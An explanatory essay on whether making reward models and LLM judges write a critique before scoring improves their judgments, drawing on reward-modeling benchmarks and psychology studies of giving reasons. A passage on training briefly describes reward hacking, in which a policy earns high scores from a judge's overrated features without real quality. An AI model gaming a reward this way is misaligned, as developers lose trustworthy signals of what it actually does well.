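# Does Making a Reward Model Explain Itself First Improve or Distort Its Judgments?

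## How a reward model scores an answer, with and without an explanation

A reward model scores another AI model's answers, usually so that developers can use the scores to train that model, which is called the policy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from large collections of writing. This alone does not make their answers helpful, correct or safe, and nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request. Developers therefore collect human judgments of answers and train a reward model to imitate them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that reward models are also useful after training, when a system can write many candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score.

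Many recent reward models write an assessment of an answer before they score it, because their developers hope that reasoning about the answer will lead to a better judgment. Whether it does depends on how the assessment and the score are connected, and on how one defines a better judgment.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

Human judgments usually come as comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The standard method, described in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), is to copy a language model, replace the final layer that produces text with one that produces a single number, and train the copy on the marked pairs. The resulting scalar reward model outputs a number and writes no text.

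To get from choices to numbers, the recipe needs an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, and r(x, B) the score of answer B, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible on average over the marked pairs. This penalty is close to zero when the chosen answer is far ahead and grows as it falls behind. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4.5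 means little on its own.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a scalar reward model that scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in physics. The correct answer, which named quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy that wrongly named quantum entanglement got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has about a 50% chance of beating the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one. If an annotator marks the correct answer as better than the long one, the penalty is −log 0.455, or about 0.79, and training raises the correct answer's score relative to the long one's. A lead of 2 would reduce the penalty to 0.13. But the annotator's mark doesn't record why the answer was better. The model has to learn from many such pairs which features go with being chosen, and it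 may learn to favor length along with accuracy.

### Verdicts in words

A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this text as a critique of the candidate answers followed by the name of the preferred one. Some generative reward models don't explain themselves. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, built one version that names the winner at once and another that first writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Hybrid models, which Wu (2025) calls semi-scalar in *Sailing by the Stars*, have one output for a number and another for a critique. Developers also often prompt an ordinary language model to grade answers, with no special training. The word "judge" covers any language model that evaluates answers, whether or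 not its scores are used in training.

A reward model that gives its verdict in words can still produce a finely graded score, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ask the model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

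A school arithmetic problem illustrates what a critique can contribute. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10, plus two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for bundling them. The proposed solution overlooks the word "each", so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concludes that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A scalar model, trained to classify solutions as right or wrong, scored this solution at 0.999. The critique-writing model worked through the steps, recalculated the bundle price, and scored it at 0.0015. The example shows how the method is meant to work, since the model can use the corrected price in its critique when it judges the solution. But it is a single example chosen by the method's inventors, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

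### One answer or two at a time

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer alone, say from 1 to 9. In pairwise judging, it compares two. The kind of scalar reward model described above learns from pairs but scores pointwise. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides pairwise judging into scoring both answers within one prompt and simply stating which is better. Putting two answers side by side makes their differences easier to see, but their order can sway the judge. The common remedy is to run every comparison twice, once in each order, and combine the verdicts.

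Training requires a number for each answer, so pairwise verdicts must be converted before they can serve as rewards. Mahan and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can be inverted to do this. If a judge gives probability p that an answer beats some fixed reference answer, the answer's reward relative to the reference is log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.8 gives a reward of about 1.39.

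Before a judge prints a score, it computes a probability for each score on the scale. These probabilities make up its judgment distribution. For example, a judge might put 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 for answer A, and 90% on 7 and 10% on 8 for answer B. If it prints the most likely score, A and B tie at 7. Averaging the scores, weighted by probability, gives A 7.4 and B 7.1, which keeps the slight preference for A.

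### Why the order of critique and score matters

Each token a language model writes depends only on the prompt and the tokens already written. A critique is therefore part of the input to the score only if the model writes it first. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, observe that when the rating comes first, one could stop the model right after it and lose only the explanation.

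Asking for an explanation can change the rating even when the explanation comes last, because the request is in the prompt, before anything the judge writes. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easier to explain. Comparing a score alone with a score followed by an explanation therefore measures the effect of the request. Comparing an explanation followed by a score with a score followed by an explanation comes closer to measuring the effect of the explanation itself, because both prompts ask for one.

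Small formatting details can determine whether a judge gives its score before or after its explanation. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, reversed the order by swapping two fields, "score" and "reasons", in the output they asked for. A prompt in *BoRP* (2026), a work on automatic evaluation, instructs the judge to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but also requires a single line of output that begins with the score. A judge that follows this format gives its score before writing any of the rationale. In thinking mode, however, a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so the score can depend on the trace wherever the visible explanation appears.

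### The score as a mixture over critiques

An explain-first judge, one that writes its critique before its score, works in two random steps. It draws a critique, and then it draws a score in the light of that critique. The overall probability of a score is

p(s | x, y) = Σ_c p(c | x, y) · p(s | x, y, c).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer (or the pair of answers, in pairwise judging), c is a critique and s is a score. After reading the prompt and the answer, the judge writes critique c with probability p(c | x, y). It then gives score s with probability p(s | x, y, c). Σ_c adds up the products of these probabilities over every critique the judge might have written. The result is a weighted average of distributions, called a mixture.

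*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) use the same sum to describe models that reason before they answer. Both papers distinguish it from the probability that the same model gives when it has to answer immediately. The two probabilities can differ even though they come from the same parameters, and the mathematics does not guarantee that the sum is more accurate.

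In a hypothetical example, a judge misses a subtle error in 70% of its critiques of a solution and catches it in 30%. It calls the solution correct with probability 0.95 after missing the error and 0.05 after catching it. The mixture, which averages over all critiques, is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A single critique instead yields either 0.95 or 0.05, both of which look confident. Since averaging over every possible critique is infeasible, Zhang and colleagues sample 32 by default and average the probability of "Yes" over them.

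Explaining can go wrong in either factor of the formula. If the judge tends to write bad critiques, such as ones that praise polish and miss errors, the problem is in p(c | x, y), and those critiques make the score less accurate. If p(s | x, y, c) is nearly the same for every c, the critique's content hardly affects the score. Even when both factors are reasonable, a judge that writes only one critique loses information, as in the example above, because one critique doesn't show how much the others it could have written would disagree.

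### What "improve" and "distort" can mean

Claims about whether explanations help a judge can refer to at least five properties, and a judge may improve on one while getting worse on another.

Most studies measure outcome accuracy, which is how often the model agrees with a reference verdict. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in sections named Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor that uses new prompts from people. Reference verdicts based on human preference can be wrong, because hurried annotators may favour an answer that only sounds right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by starting from questions with checkable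 answers. Each of its 350 pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, contains a correct and an incorrect response from the same model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as errors. A judge that guesses each time would therefore score 25%, compared with 50% on RewardBench, which matters when comparing results across benchmarks.

A reward model can be accurate on easy pairs and still be poor at telling close answers apart. The tie at 7 in the earlier example and the gap of 0.01 between superposition and entanglement are both failures of this kind. RM-Bench concentrates on such cases. It has 1,327 items in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and many of its wrong answers differ from the right ones by a subtle error.

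RM-Bench also tests whether a reward model can ignore irrelevant cues. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per item, and the hardest ones pair a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Writing a critique first might focus the model on substance, or it might justify a preference based on length by describing the longer answer as "more thorough".

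An explanation is faithful to the extent that it states what actually produced the verdict. Benchmarks that check only verdicts cannot detect unfaithful explanations. Li and colleagues stress a related weakness of pairwise judging, which is that a judge can easily pick the right one of two outcomes despite an unreliable critique. Even a critique whose every statement is true may omit the cue that decided the verdict, which *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) discusses as post-hoc rationalization. A developer who needs only the score can tolerate an unfaithful critique more easily than one who reads critiques to learn what the reward model rewards.

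The remaining property is usefulness in training. In reinforcement learning from a judge's scores, the policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common form in which the judge decides whether an answer meets a written criterion, and the answer earns that criterion's reward if the verdict is "True". Many algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt, so a judge that gives them all the same score provides no training signal. A judge that overrates some feature does more harm, because training makes that feature increasingly common. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy gets high scores without the quality they were meant to measure. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits the damage but does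 not correct the judge. Because the answers change during training, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is only indirect evidence of how well a reward model will work there.

Direct evidence requires testing the trained policy. One common test is Arena-Hard (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*), which uses 500 demanding prompts selected from real users' queries. A language-model judge writes its own solution to each prompt, then compares the policy's answer with a baseline model's. The judge may share the weaknesses of the reward model used in training, so a policy could score well either by giving better answers or by having learned what language-model judges overrate.

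## Human experiments on giving reasons for a preference

Long before reward models existed, psychologists studied whether explaining a judgment changes it. In their experiments, one group wrote down reasons before rating, much as an explain-first judge does, and a comparison group rated without giving reasons. The best-known results come from Timothy Wilson, Jonathan Schooler and their colleagues, who found that writing reasons can make people's preferences worse by several standards.

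### Strawberry jam and college courses

In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five brands of strawberry jam. The jams differed a great deal in quality. They came 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th in a ranking of 45 jams by the American product-testing magazine *Consumer Reports*, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel's protocol for the video journal JoVE. Seven trained panelists had rated each jam on 16 sensory characteristics.

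After the tasting, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their major, so both groups spent time writing. The experimenter then discarded the reasons, and the students rated the jams anonymously on a nine-point scale.

Wilson and Schooler compared the order of the students' ratings with the experts' order by means of a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. With five jams and no ties, it is

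ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20,

where d is the difference between a jam's places in the two orders. A student who liked the experts' second choice best, then their third, first, fifth and fourth, would get 0.6. A student who liked their third choice best, then their second, fifth, first and fourth, would get 0.1. The actual correlations were close to these two examples. They were 0.55 for the students who had written about their major and 0.11 for those who had explained their taste in jam, according to Newell and Shanks, in The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an article drawn from their book *Open Minded*.

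The second study compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Some students analyzed their reasons, others rated every attribute of every course, and a control group did neither. Both exercises led to choices that agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did.

### Poor criteria and flattened differences

Wilson and Schooler propose a separate mechanism for each exercise. They suggest that analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria and lead them to base their choices on those criteria. This builds on Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people may have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. Someone who has to explain a reaction therefore gives reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible, whether or not they caused it. For instance, a person might like a Monet painting at first sight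 but find it easiest to say that some colors are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. After saying so, the person may like the painting less.

One can picture this as a change in weights. Suppose someone's liking for a jam is normally 0.8 times its flavor score plus 0.2 times its texture score. Jam A scores 8 for flavor and 4 for texture, which gives 7.2. Jam B scores 5 for flavor and 8 for texture, which gives 5.6. If texture is easier to describe, writing reasons might change the weights to 0.3 for flavor and 0.7 for texture. Jam A would drop to 5.2 and jam B would rise to 7.1, so the person would now prefer jam B despite tasting nothing new.

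Rating many attributes can instead flatten the differences between options. Suppose that two courses score 9 and 3 on the one attribute that matters to a student, and that both score 6 on five others. The courses are 6 points apart on the important attribute, but only 1 point apart when all six attributes are averaged (6.5 and 5.5), so a small error could reverse their order.

The evidence for flattening comes only from the students who rated every attribute. Wilson and Schooler found that those who analyzed their reasons used as wide a range of ratings as the control group. A reward model that writes a free-form critique resembles the students who analyzed their reasons, while one that works through a long list of criteria resembles those who rated every attribute. If the parallel holds, a free-form critique could lead the model to prefer the wrong answer, and a long list of criteria could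 lead it to give nearly equal scores to answers of different quality.

### What the jam study can support

The jam study had about 25 students in each group, and five jams give only a crude measure of each student's agreement with the experts. A random ranking of five jams typically has a rank correlation with the experts' ranking of about 0.5 above or below zero. Averaging over 25 students reduces this noise to roughly 0.1 per group. The gap of 0.44 is too large to be noise alone, but the true gap could easily be half that size. The study has been famous for decades but seems never to have had a large direct replication.

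Newell and Shanks criticize the study on other grounds. They point out that the students' ratings agreed closely with their written reasons, so the students could report what their new ratings were based on, even if the reasons led them away from the experts' view. Newell and Shanks suspect that some students adjusted their ratings to look consistent. The experimenters discarded the reasons and collected the ratings anonymously, which should have weakened this motive, but students could still have felt bound by what they had written a few minutes earlier.

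Their other objection is that most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they had to recall the first jams after tasting the later ones. They may have fallen back on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version of the experiment, five participants gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that part of the harm came from explaining reactions from memory.

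Newell and Shanks object most to the popular lesson that people should trust their unconscious minds. Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making", and their control group may have thought about the jams too, since nothing prevented it. The stronger claim, that unconscious thought makes better decisions, comes mainly from the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues. In one of their experiments, people read a long series of facts about four fictional cars and then either thought about the choice or solved anagrams. Of those who solved anagrams, 60% picked the best car, compared with 25% of those who deliberated, which is no better than guessing.

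Many researchers, including Newell and Shanks, failed to reproduce this effect. A later experiment with almost 400 participants varied the distraction, the time allowed and the complexity of the decision, and about 60% chose the best option in every condition. Newell and Shanks had already questioned many such claims in their review *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Nordgren and Dijksterhuis found support for a related but narrower claim in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (2009), where deliberation made people's preferences less consistent in five experiments. The failure to reproduce the car experiment is weak evidence about the jam study, because solving anagrams and not giving reasons are different treatments.

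### Posters and later satisfaction

Expert opinion is a questionable standard for taste, because someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike, and goes on enjoying it, has made no obvious mistake. Wilson, Schooler and four co-authors acknowledged this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), where they also explained that the "expert opinion" in the course study had consisted of student evaluations. For the new experiment in that paper, they had people make a choice and asked them some weeks later how satisfied they were with it.

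Forty-three female undergraduates evaluated five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh. The other three were humorous pictures, such as a cat perched on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break", and had been much less popular in a pretest. On a questionnaire, the 22 students in the reasons group wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other 21 wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter threw the reasons into a trash can and left the room while the students rated the posters. Each student then learned unexpectedly that she could take a poster home. She picked it in private from bins of rolled-up copies, so the experimenter couldn't see her choice.

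Writing reasons shifted the students' ratings toward the humorous posters. On a nine-point scale, the Monet averaged 7.48 in the control group and 6.59 in the reasons group, while a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon averaged 3.88 in the control group and 6.17 in the reasons group. One of the 21 control students took home a humorous poster, compared with eight of the 22 who had written reasons.

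An experimenter telephoned the students an average of 25 days later and reached 40 of them. She asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The students who had written reasons were less satisfied than the control group, by about half a standard deviation on a typical question. On the day of the choice, they had liked their posters at least as much as the control group liked theirs, so the difference developed afterward.

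The written reasons help explain the change. An assistant counted an average of 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each art poster. Since nearly everyone in the control group preferred the art, these reasons probably didn't reflect what caused the students' first reactions. Students apparently found it easier to say what was good about a picture of a cat on a rope than to explain the appeal of a Monet. Even so, the attitude implied by a student's reasons had an average correlation of 0.93 with her later ratings. If an explain-first judge failed in this way, its score would follow from its critique, and the fault would lie in which critiques it tended to write.

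Wilson and colleagues believe that the reasons faded over the following weeks and that the students returned to their usual way of judging pictures. If so, students whose reasons had changed their choice should have felt regret, but those who still took an art poster should not have. The results only partly fit this prediction. The six students the researchers reached who had written reasons and taken a humorous poster were the least satisfied, with an average standard score of −0.45. But those who had written reasons and taken an art poster averaged −0.10, compared with 0.23 for control students who took one. These subgroups are small, and students' own choices determined which one they were in, so the comparison can't show whether the explanation is right. Self-selection doesn't affect the overall drop in satisfaction, because students were randomly assigned to write reasons or not.

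Some of Newell and Shanks's objections to the jam study are weaker against the poster study. The students wrote with the posters in the room, so they didn't have to explain a fading memory. A wish to seem consistent also explains the later results poorly, since it should have led students to report being happy with their choices.

### Who is affected, and by what kind of thinking

Wilson and two other colleagues found in 1989 that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analyzing the reasons for them, while knowledgeable people did not. The less knowledgeable gave more conflicting reasons, some of which went against the attitudes they already held. The poster study tested for the same pattern by grouping students by how many art courses they had taken.

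| Average rating (1–9) | Few art courses, control | Few art courses, reasons | More art courses, control | More art courses, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art posters | 7.39 | 5.56 | 6.25 | 6.50 |
| Humorous posters | 3.63 | 6.08 | 4.17 | 4.97 |

Among students with little background in art, writing reasons reversed the preference. The others preferred the art posters either way. This apparently large difference comes from only the 35 students who answered the question about art courses, about nine in each column. Tests of whether knowledge changed the effect of writing reasons fell short of the usual 0.05 threshold, both for ratings (p = 0.10) and for later satisfaction (p = 0.14). The less knowledgeable students in the reasons group were significantly less satisfied with their posters than everyone else, but this is weaker evidence that knowledge protected the others. The claim that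 knowledgeable people are less affected rests on two studies that point the same way, and the poster study adds only modest support.

Wilson and colleagues also expect explanations to do little harm when the real causes of a preference are easy to state. In their example, there are few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and those reasons are probably the true ones. A mathematical solution may be a similar case for a reward model, since the wrong step a critique points out is also what makes the solution wrong. The appeal of a poem, like that of the Monet, is harder to put into words. McMackin and Slovic later tested directly whether the effect of justifying a judgment depends on the kind of task.

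The harm seems to come from explaining a feeling rather than from paying attention to it. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who focused on how they felt, without saying why, did not change their attitudes in the same way. In another of their studies, people who analyzed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once, so more analysis may not reduce the harm.

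### Predictions that can be checked

There is less dispute over how to judge predictions, because one can compare them with what happens. In *Knowing What You'll Do*, Wilson and LaFleur (1995) ran three studies in which college students predicted whether they would act in friendly or unfriendly ways toward an acquaintance. Some students first analyzed why they would or would not act in these ways. Those students became more likely to predict that they would, but their behavior did not change, so their predictions were less accurate.

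The students' confidence stayed about the same even though their accuracy fell, so they became more overconfident. Suppose, for illustration, that people are 80% confident on average and are right 75% of the time. If giving reasons lowers their accuracy to 65% and leaves their confidence at 80%, their overconfidence grows from 5 to 15 percentage points. For someone who relies on a judge's scores, this is worse than an equal loss of accuracy with lower confidence, because they could see from the lower confidence that the scores were less reliable.

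The effects were strongest when the behavior clashed with the student's initial feeling, such as when a student predicted whether they would act friendly toward someone they disliked. This fits the idea that reasons can override an initial feeling that predicts behavior better. Wilson and LaFleur also describe a confirmation bias, in which thinking about why they might do something made students consider it more likely. A judge that begins its critique by considering why an answer might be good could similarly become biased in the answer's favor.

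A 1999 experiment by Halberstadt and Levine, cited in the review *Self-Knowledge* (Wilson and Dunn, 2004), extends the finding to events outside the forecaster's control. Analyzing reasons made fans' predictions of basketball games less accurate. A game's final score is a far less disputable standard than an expert's taste in jam.

Giving reasons can also improve people's confidence judgments if the reasons are against their own answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave people factual questions with two possible answers. They suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence for their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. When people listed reasons against their answer, their stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The tasks differ too much from Wilson and LaFleur's for a direct comparison, but together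 the results suggest that the effect of an explanation depends partly on which reasons the instructions ask for. For a reward model, the closest equivalent is a prompt that asks the model for the best case against its preferred answer before it gives a verdict.

### Describing a face

Describing something in words can also make it harder to recognize, an effect Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) called verbal overshadowing. They showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some participants then described the robber's face in writing, while others listed US states and their capitals. Everyone later tried to pick the robber out of a photo lineup. Those who had described him identified him less often, by 25 percentage points in one experiment and 22 in another.

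These estimates were imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 22-point drop ran from 0.79 to 44 points. Later experiments tended to find smaller effects, and a 2001 meta-analysis put the average at about 12 points. Even that average may have been too high, because journals had published more positive results than such small samples should have produced.

In the *Registered Replication Report*, Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in many laboratories, using the original video and lineup and a procedure agreed on with Schooler. The laboratories registered their plans in advance. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and chose from eight photographs or said the robber was not present. They also worked on a crossword puzzle for 20 minutes.

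In the first round, the organizers accidentally put the crossword after the description instead of before it. They noticed the error before analyzing any results and added a second round with the intended order.

| Order of tasks after the video | Laboratories | Drop in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, lineup | 31 | 4.01 points | 0.87 to 7.15 |
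| Crossword, description, lineup | 22 | 16.31 points | 12.14 to 20.47 |

The effect in the second round was reasonably close to the original drop of 25 points, and all 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction. In the first round, the effect was much smaller than the original 22 points. Every laboratory's confidence interval in that round included zero, so anyone who looked at one laboratory alone, or counted significant results, would have concluded that there was no effect. This is a caution for the jam and poster studies, each of which had fewer participants than the 100 a laboratory needed to join the first round. In his commentary, *Turning the Lens of Science on Itself* (2014), Schooler called the combined results unequivocal support for verbal overshadowing.

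An explain-first judge gives its score immediately after its critique, so timing matters for the comparison with reward models. In people, the effect was larger when the description came right before the lineup. But in that condition the description also came 20 minutes after the video, so Alogna and colleagues could not tell whether the larger effect came from the longer delay before the description or the shorter delay after it.

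It is also unclear whether describing the robber damaged people's memory or made them more cautious. Among participants who failed to identify him, those who had described him were more likely to say he was not present, while the others were more likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was in every lineup, so reluctance to choose anyone would by itself have reduced correct identifications. Lineups without the robber would help separate the two explanations. The same ambiguity can arise with a judge that becomes stricter after writing a critique. If it takes one point off every answer, it will accept fewer correct answers at a fixed passing score but still rank them all in the same order.

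The witnesses had to compare the lineup with a face they could no longer see, and their own description may have interfered with what they remembered. A language model that judges an answer, by contrast, still has the full answer in its input when it gives the score, though a critique might draw its attention away from part of the answer. Researchers have since given a version of the face task to AI models, which makes it possible to look for a similar effect without human memory.

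## Human experiments on having to justify a judgment

The jam and poster studies asked people to give reasons for their preferences, whose causes are hard to state. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, tested whether the harm from giving reasons depends on the kind of task. The intuitive task was to judge how well people would like certain advertisements, and the analytic task was to estimate quantities such as the length of the Amazon River. Explicit reasoning made the intuitive judgments worse by an objective measure but improved performance on the analytic task.

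Writing reasons helped performance on one task and harmed it on the other. If it merely tired or distracted people, it should have harmed both, and if extra thought were always useful, it should have helped both. The two tasks differ in many ways, including how much relevant knowledge people can state, so this result alone doesn't show which difference matters.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed that judgments are more accurate when the way of thinking, intuitive or analytical, matches the task. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, reports that Hammond and his collaborators found support for this among highway engineers who judged the safety of roads. Hammond also expected intuition and analysis to produce different errors. Intuition blends many cues, so its answers are rarely exactly right but, unless it is biased, rarely far off. Analysis can give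 exactly the right answer, but a single mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point, can make the answer very wrong.

Whether frequent small errors are worse than rare large ones depends on how error is measured. Suppose the true value is 100 in each of ten problems. One person relies on intuition and is off by 10 every time. Another calculates, gets nine answers exactly right, and once answers 1,000. The second person is right far more often but has an average error of 90, compared with 10 for the first. A critique that contains calculations could likewise raise a reward model's accuracy while making its occasional errors larger.

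### Judging analogies

In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) studied a judgment in which the relevant evidence is known but awkward to describe. Participants read pairs of short stories and rated how sound the match was. In one story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. An analogous story has different characters but the same chain of causes: a country fires badly aimed missiles at its neighbor, the neighbor offers to sell it computers, and the attacker promises peace. In a superficially similar story, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her with a bolt fitted with them.

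The first experiment had 72 students and the second had 128. They read each pair of stories for two minutes, turned the page, and rated the match from 1 to 5. Before rating, some spent three minutes writing reasons for their rating, while others wrote down what they remembered of the first story or worked on a crossword. The second experiment added a group that rated the match immediately.

| Experiment and task before rating | Analogous pairs | Superficially similar pairs | Gap |
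|---|---|---|---|
| First: crossword | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| First: recall | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| First: reasons | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Second: no task | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Second: crossword | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Second: recall | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Second: reasons | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |

Writing reasons raised the students' ratings across all types of story, by 0.85 standard deviations over the control group in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second. Higher ratings alone would not change which pairs a student ranked highest. The smaller gap between good and superficial matches is more serious because it means the ratings carried less information about what the students were supposed to judge.

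The evidence for the smaller gap is weaker than the evidence for generosity. In the first experiment, the difference between groups could easily have been due to chance. In the second, students who wrote reasons gave significantly less weight to a shared plot. That result came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Combining the experiments, Sieck and colleagues estimated a probability of about 97% that justification reduces discrimination, and described the effect as small.

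The written reasons show what the students attended to. In the first experiment, students each listed an average of 45.7 similarities and 7.1 differences over the 12 pairs. Most comparisons were about single events, such as an attack in both stories. Comparisons of whole plots were rarer, and only 24% of them gave any detail. Of the claims that two stories shared a plot, 42% were false. Students whose reasons contained a larger share of similarities tended to give higher ratings.

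Sieck and colleagues explain both effects by what writing brings to mind. People look for similarities, and the ones they write down become more prominent when they rate. Surface features are easier to describe than a chain of causes, so they gain influence. Recalling a story also raised the ratings somewhat, which suggests that rehearsal alone accounts for part of the generosity. If this explanation is right, students who wrote more about shared plots should have been better at telling good analogies from bad ones, but the correlation was only 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.21 in the second, and neither was significant. The false claims about plots may have weakened these correlations.

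The students could not look back at the stories while they wrote, so memory may have contributed to the harm, as it may have in the jam study. A judge that compares an answer with a reference solution faces a similar task, even without the memory problem. If the judge writes a critique listing the terms and steps the two share, it could give a high score to an answer whose argument fails.

### Justifying a judgment to someone else

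In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's views or actions to others. In an influential 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically only under certain conditions. People need to know they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and their audience should be well informed and interested in both accuracy and how they reach their judgment. They also shouldn't know the audience's views, since they could then simply adopt them.

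A doctor under process accountability has to explain how she reached a diagnosis, while under outcome accountability only its correctness counts. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) summarizes earlier research in which process accountability often led to better judgments than outcome accountability. In experiments by Bart de Langhe and colleagues, this advantage appeared when the right answer was a weighted sum of the available cues, but not when the cues combined in a more complicated way. Many of these studies had no group without accountability, so their results could mean that process accountability improves judgments or that outcome accountability makes them worse.

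Process accountability also leads people to use more information, including irrelevant information. In a 1989 study by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, participants predicted students' grades. Irrelevant personal details pulled their predictions away from what the useful evidence implied, especially when they expected to justify those predictions. For example, a student's long study hours might suggest a grade average of 3.6, but a remark about how often he plays tennis might lower the prediction to 3.3. A critique that comments on every feature of an answer could similarly reduce the weight given to the important ones.

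Expecting to justify a choice can also affect which option people choose. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, suggested that people who are unsure of their preferences pick the option with the best available reason. He tested this with the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more popular. In one choice, students compared a $1.90 beer with a quality rating of 65 and a $2.80 beer rated 75. Some also saw a $3.10 beer rated 75, plainly a worse buy than the $2.80 beer, while others saw a $2.20 beer rated 65, plainly a worse buy than the $1.90 beer. Neither addition changes how the original two compare.

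Simonson told some of the 372 students that their choices were confidential. He told the others that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask for a justification. In the confidential group, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the extra option made it look good, and 57% chose it when the extra option favored its rival, a difference of 10 points. Among students who expected to justify themselves, the shares were 87% and 53%, a difference of 34 points. Across the four beers and cars he tested, the difference averaged about 17 points larger in the group that expected to justify its choices.

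His statistical model gives a similar result. It uses an option's attributes to estimate the odds that a student chooses it. Clearly beating another option in the set multiplies those odds by about 3.2 in the confidential group (adding 1.17 to the log-odds) and by about 5.0 in the group that expected to justify their choices (adding a further 0.44).

Simonson also studied the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it lies between two extremes. The effect was strong, with an average gain of 17.5 percentage points. Expecting to justify the choice made it stronger in a pilot study but added only 2.6 points in the main study, which was not significant. A separate group of 100 students thought that others would be less likely to criticize a compromise but not that it would be easier to justify, which may explain the small increase. They thought a clearly superior option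 would be both less likely to be criticized and easier to justify.

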